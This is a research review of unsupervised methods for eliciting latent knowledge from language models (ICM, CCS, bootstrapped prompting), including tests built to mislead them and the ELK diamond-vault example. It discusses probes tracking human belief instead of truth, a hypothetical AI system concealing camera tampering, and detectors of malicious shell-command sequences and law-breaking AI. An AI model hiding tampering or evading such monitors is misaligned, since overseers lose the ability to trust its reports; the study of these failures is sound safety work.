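The datasets are public, so the models may have seen the questions and answers during pretraining, which is called data contamination. Contamination would make ICM look better at eliciting knowledge than it is on new questions. Wen and colleagues can't rule it out because they have no access to Llama's pretraining data, but they give several reasons to worry less about it.

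One piece of evidence that the pretrained models had not memorised the answers is that they scored close to chance when prompted without examples. This evidence is weak, because a model could have memorised the answers and still do badly without examples to make the task clear.

The ICM paper also notes that GSM8K and TruthfulQA were turned into true-or-false tasks, which differ from the published format, and that Llama models lack the signs of leaked benchmark data that other researchers found in Qwen models. The best evidence against leakage comes from using ICM on private preference data from Anthropic's production training, which the paper says was not in the model's pretraining data.

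### Training an assistant

In the production experiments, ICM's labels for pairs of replies replaced human ratings in training a reward model and then an assistant. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A separate reward model that Anthropic used in production scored the resulting assistant higher than a human-supervised counterpart in 60% of comparisons.

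The January 2026 revision uses a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and its results are more mixed. The two assistants performed equally well on average. The unsupervised one did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were of higher quality. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

Reward models trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat those trained on 512 pairs labelled by people, by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. When people also labelled 5,000 pairs, ICM stayed slightly ahead with Haiku but fell behind with Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%.

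The stronger model gained more from good human labels, which is a little awkward for a method meant for very capable models. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to work better once models are far better than people at the task. They may well be right, but these experiments can't show it because they used tasks on which people can still give good labels.

### Does coherence matter, or only accuracy?

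Wen and colleagues tested whether the models tolerate wrong labels well enough that any set as accurate as ICM's would have worked. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until the accuracy matched ICM's. Prompts with these labels did substantially worse on all the benchmarks.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran a newer version of this test on survey questions, where the task was to predict the majority opinion in a country or among supporters of a political party. They randomly altered ICM's labels to make them less coherent while keeping their accuracy within half a point of the original. Accuracy on new questions fell by about eight points on both surveys, and on the international one it dropped to the level of a model given no examples.

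A likely explanation is that ICM's mistakes are ones the model would make anyway, so they fit the pattern it finds in the other labels, while random mistakes disrupt that pattern. If so, labels that agree with the model's existing views do well on this kind of test, and a good result is no reason to think that ICM corrects those views where they are wrong.

Wen and colleagues also tested the search without the consistency rules. It then almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label, but this rarely happened on TruthfulQA. They conclude that mutual predictability is mainly responsible for the method's results, and that the rules mainly prevent an occasional collapse into a single label.

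In the comments on Wen and colleagues' announcement of the method, a researcher supervising follow-up experiments soon said they had become more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential. Another, who was replicating the work, thought that consistency and the use of words like "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts mattered much more.

### Simpler methods do almost as well

In the study that grew out of the follow-up experiments, Shrivastava and colleagues listed five possible explanations for ICM's performance: showing the model examples, even randomly labelled ones; reusing its predictions as new examples; starting with its most confident predictions; enforcing consistency; and maximising mutual predictability. They then used these elements to build methods that need little compute, without directly maximising mutual predictability.

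The main one is bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which the model first labels a random sample without seeing any examples. The researchers put eight of these predictions in a prompt, four "true" and four "false", and the model uses them to label a new sample. They then put up to 128 of the new predictions in the prompt for the test questions. Wrong labels in the first round may do little harm, because the examples still show the model the kind of task, and better predictions in one round give it better examples in the next. Using equal numbers of "true" and "false" examples prevents a long run of identical labels.

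Even random labels helped a lot. On GSM8K, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, to 61%, while prompts with golden labels peaked at about 68%. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of few-shot prompting with golden labels. Across the three main datasets, random labels recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many golden-labeled examples.

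Bootstrapping combined with consistency recovered 83–100% of that gap. When used to generate labels for fine-tuning, the same combination recovered 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on golden labels. So a few rounds of prompting can achieve most of what the search was designed to do. Mutual predictability is still relevant, since each round chooses labels that the model finds likely given earlier ones, which tends to raise it. But maximising it directly seems largely unnecessary on these datasets.

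Part of the original gain may also have come from a flaw in the prompts, which ended with a space. Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word after a space. Removing it slightly improved results for prompts without examples and led to a larger improvement for prompts with randomly labeled examples, so the original baselines were probably too low.

The match with golden labels did not hold on a larger training set. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. The researchers think that large fine-tuning runs teach the model something new, which elicitation can't do. They did not test ICM at this size.

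They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and settings that the original team confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached 65% and then fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels to identify it. Other researchers told them of similar problems, but Mahbub and colleagues got good results in their own runs.

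ICM also needs a lot of computation. Each time it considers a label, it recalculates the probability of every label already in the set, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples. For 256 examples, this means at least 33,000 runs of the model. With the larger Llama on four high-end graphics processors, ICM took hours, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues therefore used bootstrapping instead of ICM in their experiments.

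### Why might coherent labels be correct?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory that covers both methods. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability. For three answers, this is:

log p(a₁) + log p(a₂ | a₁) + log p(a₃ | a₁, a₂)

The more probable a set of answers is, the fewer bits it takes to write down using the model's probabilities. A set with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the set of answers that takes the fewest bits.

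Short descriptions are useful only if the probabilities behind them are good. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods of this type, the one with the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy uses the probabilities closest to those of the process that generated the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available in practice. On this account, the supervision comes from the pretraining data, which would also explain why ICM can't discover a preference for poems about the sun.

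ICM's score differs from this definition because it predicts every label from all the others. In the formula above, the first answer is predicted without any other answers, so a strange pattern is penalized if its first label is unlikely. If the first "True" in the all-true labelling had a probability of only 0.3, the joint probability would include that 0.3, but ICM's score would include only the 0.95 that each label gets once the others are in place. Qiu and colleagues connect this with an old worry in philosophy about beliefs that justify each other in a circle.

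The theorem applies when some questions have correct labels and others are unlabelled, and the lower bound it guarantees may be low. It also does not establish how close a model's probabilities are to the truth on questions that people usually get wrong.

### Moral judgements and group values

Maths problems have definite answers, but developers would also like to elicit judgements about what is right. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral questions in 2026, using four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice, ICM's labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time for every model. Fine-tuning on them did about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, and slightly better for three of the four models. (The comparison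 is not quite like for like, because the human-labelled versions started from chat models.)

Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, varied with the kind of question. On commonsense morality, ICM raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, it raised the same model's accuracy from 49% to only 60%, and the largest Llama's from 76% to 82%. Some of the commonsense cases come from a public Reddit forum, so the 96% may be inflated by cases the model saw in training.

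Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements that members of some group have, or should have, a particular human right. Pretrained models failed to affirm the right in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9%, and ICM in 4.1%. ICM's lower error rate could reflect less bias or just more uniform answers, because a method that answered "true" to everything would make no errors, and mutual predictability rewards giving every statement the same label.

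In the survey experiments by Mahbub and colleagues, ICM's labels worked as well on average as the real majority opinions when used as examples in a prompt. Accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the real opinions on the international survey, and 81.9% and 81.0% on the American one. But there was no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell. OLMo-3-7B, a small model, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of four datasets.

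For each of three countries where ICM did badly, the researchers added four real survey answers, on the questions whose labels were hardest for the model to predict, and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. They used a single random seed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the result suggests that a few well-chosen labels can help a lot where the model's own knowledge is limited.

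## Why test on cases built to make the methods fail?

CCS and ICM both look for answers that fit together, and on standard datasets those answers are often correct. Critics worry that they are correct for a reason that won't hold on the tasks these methods are meant for. The argument runs as follows:

1. An unsupervised method searches for a coherent labelling. For CCS this means one that respects negation, and for ICM one in which the model can predict each label from the others.
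2. The true labels are coherent, but so are many others. Labels that record whether a statement is widely believed can fit together just as well.
3. Without correct labels, the method settles on whichever coherent labelling is most salient to the model, given the wording of the task.
4. On ordinary benchmarks that may well be the truth, because the questions are clear and little else in them stands out. Harder tasks may be less tidy.
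5. On those harder tasks nobody has the correct labels, so nobody would notice if the method had found something else.

### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the CCS loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be 1 when the right answer is "yes", 1 when the question contains the letter z, or the result of a coin toss. Now define a probe by:

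p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its output for each question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h(q). An optimal probe can therefore represent any feature.

Real probes produce only numbers strictly between 0 and 1, so a second theorem covers them. Given any trained probe and any set of answers, you can make it give those answers by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever its own answer differs. The pair (0.9, 0.2), for example, becomes (0.1, 0.8). Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1, so the consistency term is 0.01 for each. The symmetrical version of the confidence term, which is the square of the smallest distance from 0 or 1, is also 0.01 for each. The answer has changed from "yes"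 to "no", but the loss is still 0.02. For 1,000 questions, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sets of answers can share the same loss.

The theorems allow the probe to give any text any score, but CCS uses linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the theorems don't show that training would find one of the bad probes.

The restriction offers some protection. A linear probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred training questions, but a probe fitted to random labels would be useless on new questions. To keep working on new questions, the probe has to follow a feature that the model represents along some direction in its activations. This rules out random labellings but not other features that the model represents in this way, and only experiments can show whether CCS picks up one of those instead.

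### Inserted words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran such experiments on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion) and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They tested CCS, PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method that they used to divide the points into two clusters. They trained each probe from 50 random starts.

The first experiment used contrast pairs made from film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the two answers. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts in the pair for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, accuracy at identifying the sentiment fell to 50% for all three methods (PCA, k-means and CCS). PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS results depended on the random start, and many of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

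This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end with the same word, but CCS is trained to give them opposite scores. The table shows how it can happen, with 1 standing for "Banana" and "positive" and −1 for "Shed" and "negative".

| End of text | Added word | Label | Word × label |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | −1 | 1 | −1 |
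| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A probe that followed only the added word would give both texts in a pair the same score and so have a high loss. A probe that followed only the label would give them opposite scores, but normalisation removes the label. The product of the two also gives opposite scores, and normalisation does not remove it because it averages zero over the "positive" texts and over the "negative" ones. A probe that follows the product classifies every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative. A linear probe could do this only if Chinchilla's activations represented the product along its own direction, which they evidently did.

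Truth has the same form, because it is the product of the label and the review's actual sentiment. A stronger normalisation that removed all such products would also remove truth.

The effect did not appear in every test. When the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still found the right topics on Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the added word. The instruction-trained T5 was less affected, although some of its CCS probes also learned the added word. The original CCS procedure would have kept only the probe with the lowest loss, which might have eliminated some of the bad probes, but the theorems give no reason to expect that.

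On the ordinary T5, all the unsupervised methods were close to chance at identifying topics, while a probe trained with correct labels succeeded. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model represented the topics, but not saliently enough. This is plausible, but they tested the labelled probe on its own training examples, which could have inflated its accuracy considerably.

Real datasets don't have the word "banana" inserted at random, so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with Alice's opinion chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted her opinion accurately and the sentiment poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in the ordinary T5 and at every layer the researchers examined in Chinchilla. For the instruction-trained T5, they used five mentions.

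This result is somewhat weaker evidence against the probes than it looks. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then asked "What do you think?", so agreeing with her was arguably the natural continuation. Farquhar and colleagues also note that a probe could get the same result by checking whether two words in the prompt match, without tracking anyone's beliefs. Still, the probes were not classifying the reviews by sentiment.

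In the third experiment, the prompt included examples of Alice identifying the topics of three other texts, and an explanation that she always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she is an anti-capitalist. It did not include her opinion on the text being tested. Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means were accurate on both, as were the methods on the instruction-trained T5.

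The researchers had used only the other topics to decide which of the probe's two groups meant "true". Someone who can check easy questions but not hard ones would have to do something similar, and here that check would not have revealed that the probe was systematically wrong about companies.

Finally, Farquhar and colleagues varied only the instructions, using TruthfulQA. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and not to fall for common myths raised accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models. They think these instructions should not matter to a method that detects truth. That seems too strong, since a warning about myths could well lead the model to assess whether an answer is true instead of whether it is popular. But the result means that somebody has to choose the wording, and it is hard to know which is best without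 labels.

### Would a better criterion solve the problem?

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, was more optimistic. In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), he argued that researchers may be able to recover superhuman beliefs from a model's representations. As Farquhar and colleagues describe his view, only a few features will behave like knowledge, so people could list them all and identify the model's own knowledge among them.

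They reply that the list would probably be long. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. Nobody in the dispute has counted the features, so this is only an expectation. Even a short list would leave the problem of choosing between two candidates that agree on everything people can check.

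In the ICM paper, Wen and colleagues accept that many prominent features satisfy simple consistency rules. They say that mutual predictability addresses this, and it does in part. Suppose ICM has to label 100 solutions to maths problems, two for each problem, and a character called Alice endorses one solution in each pair at random. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the labels follow | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability (P) |
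|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.50 | −69.3 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | −16.3 |
| Alice's endorsement | 0.98 | −2.0 |

Mutual predictability easily rules out the coin tosses, which the CCS loss could not do. But Alice's endorsements score best. They never break the rule against two different answers both being true. They are also easier to predict than correctness, because the model only has to read the prompt to find them but has to do the maths to judge a solution. This advantage grows as the task gets harder for the model.

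ICM may resist such distractions because it prompts the model to judge whether a claim is true. The model's understanding of "true" may move the early labels towards correctness before they settle on another pattern. Whether this effect is strong enough will depend on the model and the distraction.

There is also some evidence that changing the criterion may not help much. CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than expected from two independent methods with their accuracies. (Two independent methods, each right 80% of the time, would agree on 68% of questions.) Farquhar and colleagues take this as a hint that methods with other motivations may behave similarly. This evidence is weak because CCS and PCA use the same contrast pairs and normalisation, and ICM uses neither.

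The sun-poem experiment, in which ICM did no better than guessing, failed for a different reason. Wen and colleagues wanted the poem that mentioned the sun, but they gave Llama 70B no information that indicated this. They designed the task to be impossible, and a human critic with the same instructions would have failed too. A better task description would fix this. With Alice, the method may follow something other than the instructions even when they are clear and the model has the necessary ability.

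If a model saw a few dozen pairs of poems labelled by whether they mention the sun, it would probably notice the pattern and predict the remaining labels with confidence. So the labels the researchers wanted were probably very coherent, but nothing steered ICM's search towards them. It presumably found labels that reflected ordinary ideas about good poetry, and only a comparison with the golden labels showed that these were the wrong ones.

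### A model of what people believe

Researchers can't remove a model's knowledge of human opinion the way they can remove Alice from a prompt. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained why this matters using an imaginary vault that contains a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault's defences. Part of it, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system learns to choose plans they would approve. A plan can produce good footage either by keeping the diamond safe or by letting a thief take it and tampering with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage in the second case, its internal state presumably contains information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train another component, the reporter, to use this information to answer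 questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

The natural approach is to train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator works out what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and puts it in human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe.

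| Diamond | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Diamond on its pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Stolen openly | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| Stolen after hidden tampering | Diamond on its pedestal | "No" | "Yes" |

Training can include only the first two cases, because people would give the wrong answer in the third. If people mislabeled some examples, the human simulator would reproduce their mistakes and so score higher in training than the direct translator.

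Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation where that training would still produce a human simulator. The builder might have the questions answered by someone who operated the vault and knows what they did. The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a better-informed person. The builder might penalise complicated reporters, reasoning that simulating a whole person is complicated. But if the predictor represents the world in a vast and unfamiliar way, translating that representation into human terms could be even more complicated.

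The builder might also penalise inconsistency. If two break-ins are nearly identical but a person could notice the tampering in only one, a human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which would look suspicious. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to play the "look consistent game" and do more than imitate human answers one case at a time. CCS and ICM both reward consistency, so this objection applies directly to them.

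Unsupervised methods avoid one cause of the problem, because they never reward a model for copying a labeller's mistakes. However, people's beliefs are usually coherent too. Someone who is 95% sure that the diamond is in the vault should be 5% sure that it isn't, and a probe that reported those two numbers would have a CCS loss of only 0.0025. A model trained on human writing should also be good at predicting what people would say, so labels that follow human opinion could score highly on mutual predictability. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that methods with more sophisticated consistency checks would still be vulnerable, because a simulated person's beliefs could pass them all.

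ICM's score of 90.9% on TruthfulQA counts against the crudest version of this worry, because even allowing for the help it had from golden labels, ICM was clearly not just repeating common misconceptions. But well-informed people know the answers to TruthfulQA's questions. A model simulating such a person would do equally well on them, and would fail on a question that no person can answer.

### How an error could stay hidden

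Ordinary benchmarks are bad at detecting this kind of failure because truth usually goes together with the features a method might mistake for it. Suppose the majority view is correct on 98% of 500 yes-or-no questions. A method's score can then differ by at most 2 percentage points depending on whether it tracks truth or popular opinion. At a score of around 85%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so researchers would struggle to tell which it is tracking. On questions where popular opinion is wrong half of the time, the difference could be as large as 50 points. The main reason to construct tests deliberately is to separate truth from the features that normally accompany it.

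When a supervised method fails in use, people can often tell by comparing its output with the right answers. Canavan and colleagues describe a case where they can't, in which unsupervised elicitation is used to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the detector has learned to flag whatever would look illegal to a person, it will report nothing in exactly the cases it is supposed to catch. A working detector would also report nothing if every system were behaving well, so the people relying on it would have no reason to suspect a fault. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed until it became catastrophic, and that results from standard maths and preference datasets are likely to be too optimistic.

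Going back to supervision may not help either, because developers would then need accurate labels for tasks that people can't do. Farquhar and colleagues say it is unclear which of the two problems is harder.

### Are such tests fair?

One complaint about these cases is that they are unrealistic. Anyone who understands how a method works can probably invent data that will break it, but that is little evidence of how often real data would. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their inserted words are a drastic case. Canavan and colleagues use mostly more natural datasets, but they also admit that some are not very realistic. One mixed maths problems with political claims, which were so different that some methods separated the examples by source dataset.

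Christiano and colleagues go further and reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one possible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They fear that a strategy that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. They also think that simple imaginary cases allow faster progress than experiments on messy real systems. These are good reasons for a research group to set itself a high standard, but weaker reasons to reject a method someone wants to use now, when the alternative may be human labels with known errors.

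How realistic a test needs to be depends on the claim. A single clear counterexample, even one made by adding words like "Banana", refutes the claim that consistency is enough to identify truth. But a test of whether a method will work on medical questions or computer code should resemble those tasks. The 2023 results partly support the critics, because the effects were less reliable in more natural tests. The added words made all three methods fail on film reviews with Chinchilla, while Alice's dislike of companies misled only CCS, in about half of its runs.

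The other complaint is that passing such a test proves little. The test covers only the failures that somebody thought of. Developers can also fix a known distraction, for instance by stripping opinions out of prompts, without making the method any better at finding truth. Canavan and colleagues give a similar warning about their own datasets, noting that real tasks may pose difficulties that nobody foresaw.

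This objection has no complete answer, but it applies more strongly to ordinary benchmarks, where a method can succeed without anyone having tried to mislead it. A test that includes a prominent, mistaken opinion can at least show that a method isn't following that opinion. Passing many different tests of this kind would be better evidence, particularly if the method's developers had not seen them in advance. Failing one test is more informative than passing one. If a single sentence about Alice can change what a method finds, it would be unwise to trust its labels on a real dataset unless someone has looked for similar distractions, and people may not know to look for some of them.

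## What happens on datasets built to mislead the methods?

The inserted words and Alice's opinions misled probes on film reviews and topics, which are fairly easy tasks. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested prompting methods and easy-to-hard methods as well as unsupervised probes, using mostly more natural datasets. Their datasets contain three difficulties that they expect in real use: a feature that stands out more than truth, training examples that are nearly all of one kind, and questions with no definite answer. None of the dozen methods they tried did reliably well on any of the three.

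### What each method learns from

Every method starts with a pretrained Llama 3.1 model, and most then learn from unlabelled hard examples, labelled easy ones, or both. None of them receives information about which distractions the data contains, how many examples are correct, or which questions have an answer. Two additional methods, called ceilings, receive this information to show how much it can improve the model's performance.

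The model answers without writing out any reasoning. Prompting methods score a claim by subtracting the log-probability of "False" from that of "True", so if the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.3, the score is about 0.69. Probes subtract the score of the "No" text from that of the "Yes" text.

| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting, random probe | Nothing |
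| Few-shot prompting with random labels | Hard examples with random labels |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Hard examples with the model's own earlier predictions |
| CCS, PCA | Contrast pairs made from hard examples |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled number comparisons |
| CCS with easy labels | Contrast pairs from hard examples, and labelled number comparisons |
| Ensembles of probes | Hard examples, and in some versions labelled number comparisons |
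| Golden few-shot prompting, supervised probe (ceilings) | Hard examples with golden labels |

The easy dataset consists of statements that one number is larger than another. The labels are indisputable, but comparing numbers is very different from checking political facts or reading computer code. In early trials, adding other simple datasets made little difference.

### When something stands out more than truth

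The first test uses GSM8K, the school maths problems from the ICM experiments. Each prompt contains a problem and two solutions, one of them correct, and the model judges the claim that the first is more correct than the second. For example, a problem might ask how many rolls a baker has left after making three trays of 12 and selling 20. One solution correctly gives 16, and the other gives 12 because it miscalculates 3 × 12 as 32.

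The researchers then added one of three distractions, without regard to which solution was correct:

- **Sycophancy:** the person asking is unsure, but mentions that a professor said the answer is 12 (or 16).
- **Punctuation:** one solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- **Tense:** one solution is in the past or future tense.

The professor's answers reduced accuracy the most. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for punctuation and less than 2 for tense. A method that always copied the professor would be right half of the time. A fall from 80% to 70% would therefore mean that a method copied the professor on about a third of the questions and judged the rest as before.

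Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That is plausible, but they infer salience from how much each feature misleads the methods. To predict which features will mislead the methods on a new dataset, we would need to measure salience separately, for instance by how much of the variation in the activations each feature explains.

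The task is to pick the more correct solution, and a person who had checked the sums would ignore the professor. A model trained to predict text still has some reason to agree with the professor, because text from the internet probably contains far more professors who are right about school arithmetic than professors who are wrong.

The next dataset, LIAR, already contains a distraction, so the researchers did not add one. It consists of political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, each labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, which are uncorrelated. A typical statement might be "The governor cut school funding three years in a row". The researchers asked the model either whether the statement was factually correct or whether it was left-wing, and changed only that question.

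When the question was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. When the question was about factual correctness, the answers from every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched the political labels better.

Gaps in the model's knowledge may be part of the explanation, along with salience. Checking a claim about school funding requires specific facts, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama in this test may never have learned many of them, whereas political leaning is often apparent from the wording. The PCA ensemble results suggest that the model had some information about correctness, but the test would be more convincing with a larger model or with facts the model has been shown to have learned.

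The easy-to-hard probe's failure is harder to explain because its training data contained only numbers, not politics. The model may tend to treat one side's political statements as true, so a probe trained to detect what the model treats as true would also detect political leaning. If so, the probe is working correctly, and the bias comes from the model.

Civil Comments is a collection of comments from news sites, labeled for several kinds of incivility. The researchers asked either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. Toxicity was more salient. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped few-shot prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better.

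PCA ensembles avoided the distraction on LIAR but not on Civil Comments, and the reverse was true of bootstrapping. Someone with a new, unlabeled dataset would therefore not know which method to trust.

### When nearly all the training examples are alike

Developers often want to detect something rare, such as malicious code among mostly harmless programs. They can't balance the training data without labels, and imbalance is a particular problem for CCS and PCA.

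Normalisation forces a linear probe's scores on the training claims to average zero. If 99 of 100 claims are correct and the probe gives each correct claim a score of 1, it has to give the incorrect one a score of −99. A feature that divides the claims roughly in half is much easier to find.

The problem is worse if every claim is correct, because normalisation should then remove information about truth along with the wording. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post by the same researchers, adds that once the two groups have the same average, a classifier trained with a convex loss (one where any local minimum is also a global minimum) can't learn to tell them apart. This applies to ordinary linear probes trained with labels. CCS and PCA don't use a convex loss, so they might still be able to separate the groups.

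Canavan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by varying the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, they did at least as well as on balanced data. By the argument above, both extremes should be equally bad, and the researchers call the result surprising.

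A possible explanation is that wrong solutions differ in how obviously wrong they are. If three of them have activations of −3, −2 and −1 along the direction for truth, subtracting the average leaves −1, 0 and 1, so a probe can still find the direction. If three correct solutions all have activations of 2, subtracting the average leaves only zeros. One could test this explanation by checking whether activations along a supervised probe's direction vary more among wrong solutions than among right ones. Until someone tests this, the result is no reason to expect lopsided data to be harmless elsewhere.

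It was harmful on Ctrl-Z, a dataset of sequences of ten shell commands (typed instructions to a computer). Each sequence comes with a description of a routine system administration task. In the safe sequences, the commands attempt that task. In the malicious ones, they also download a harmless stand-in for malware and run it at the tenth step. The dataset has 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, with about two safe sequences for each malicious one. No task appears in both the training and the test data.

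The researchers made training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, then measured how well each method ranked safe test sequences above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% were safe, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe:

| Model | AUROC of easy-to-hard probe |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.87 |

The easy-to-hard probe never uses the shell commands in training, so their balance can't affect it. It works only if a direction learned from comparing numbers also separates safe commands from malicious ones, and on the smaller 8B model that direction separated them poorly. CCS reached 0.75 on the same model when the training data was balanced, so the model contained more information than the easy-to-hard probe used.

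Even 0.87 would be too low for many uses. If the scores of safe and malicious sequences followed bell curves of the same width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of safe sequences would catch about 48% of malicious ones. Among 10,000 sequences with 100 malicious ones, it would flag 495 safe sequences and about 48 malicious ones.

Unsupervised methods did badly even when the training set was evenly split between safe and malicious sequences. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a method that sorted them by length would rank them little better than chance.

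The dataset also has a clue that could have made the task too easy. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that only recognised the weaker model's style would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one 58% of the time and tie otherwise. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.58 + 0.21 = 0.79. There is no evidence that any method used this clue, and most scored below 0.79.

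However, the prompts for this dataset use the formatting markers of a chat assistant, although the models had no chat training. A pretrained model may handle those markers poorly, so a more natural prompt might have improved the results.

### Questions without a right answer

Some questions are too hard for a model, and others have no factual answer. A method should be confident about what the model knows and unsure about the rest. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political opinions and ran the methods on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. One political item pairs a question about how the law should treat the right to bear arms with a proposed answer defending it as part of personal liberty. A good method would give correct maths solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political opinions scores in between.

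The researchers measured this with two numbers. One is the AUROC on the maths solutions alone. The other is relative confidence, which compares how widely the scores spread on the two subjects. Write G for the scores on maths and P for the scores on politics, with means μ_G and μ_P:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) ÷ [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

The denominator is the variance of all the scores when half of them come from each subject. The last term increases it if one subject gets higher scores than the other on average. Here are some invented cases:

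| Behaviour of the method | Var(G) | Var(P) | μ_G − μ_P | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident on maths, unsure on politics | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 96% |
| Equally confident on both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Separates maths from politics | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2 | 2% |

Relative confidence does not measure accuracy, since a method that gave confident but wrong answers about maths would also score well. It has to be read together with the AUROC.

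Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on maths, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the maths and political scores have equal means, the standard deviation of the political scores was more than 82% of that of the maths scores. The methods were therefore nearly as confident about gun rights as about arithmetic, or more confident.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated maths from politics, which is a consistent way to divide the dataset but has nothing to do with truth. Bootstrapped prompting ranked maths solutions well but treated political opinions as facts, and Canavan and colleagues report that it marked all the liberal answers as correct. A PCA ensemble weighted by performance on the easy data ranked the maths solutions less well.

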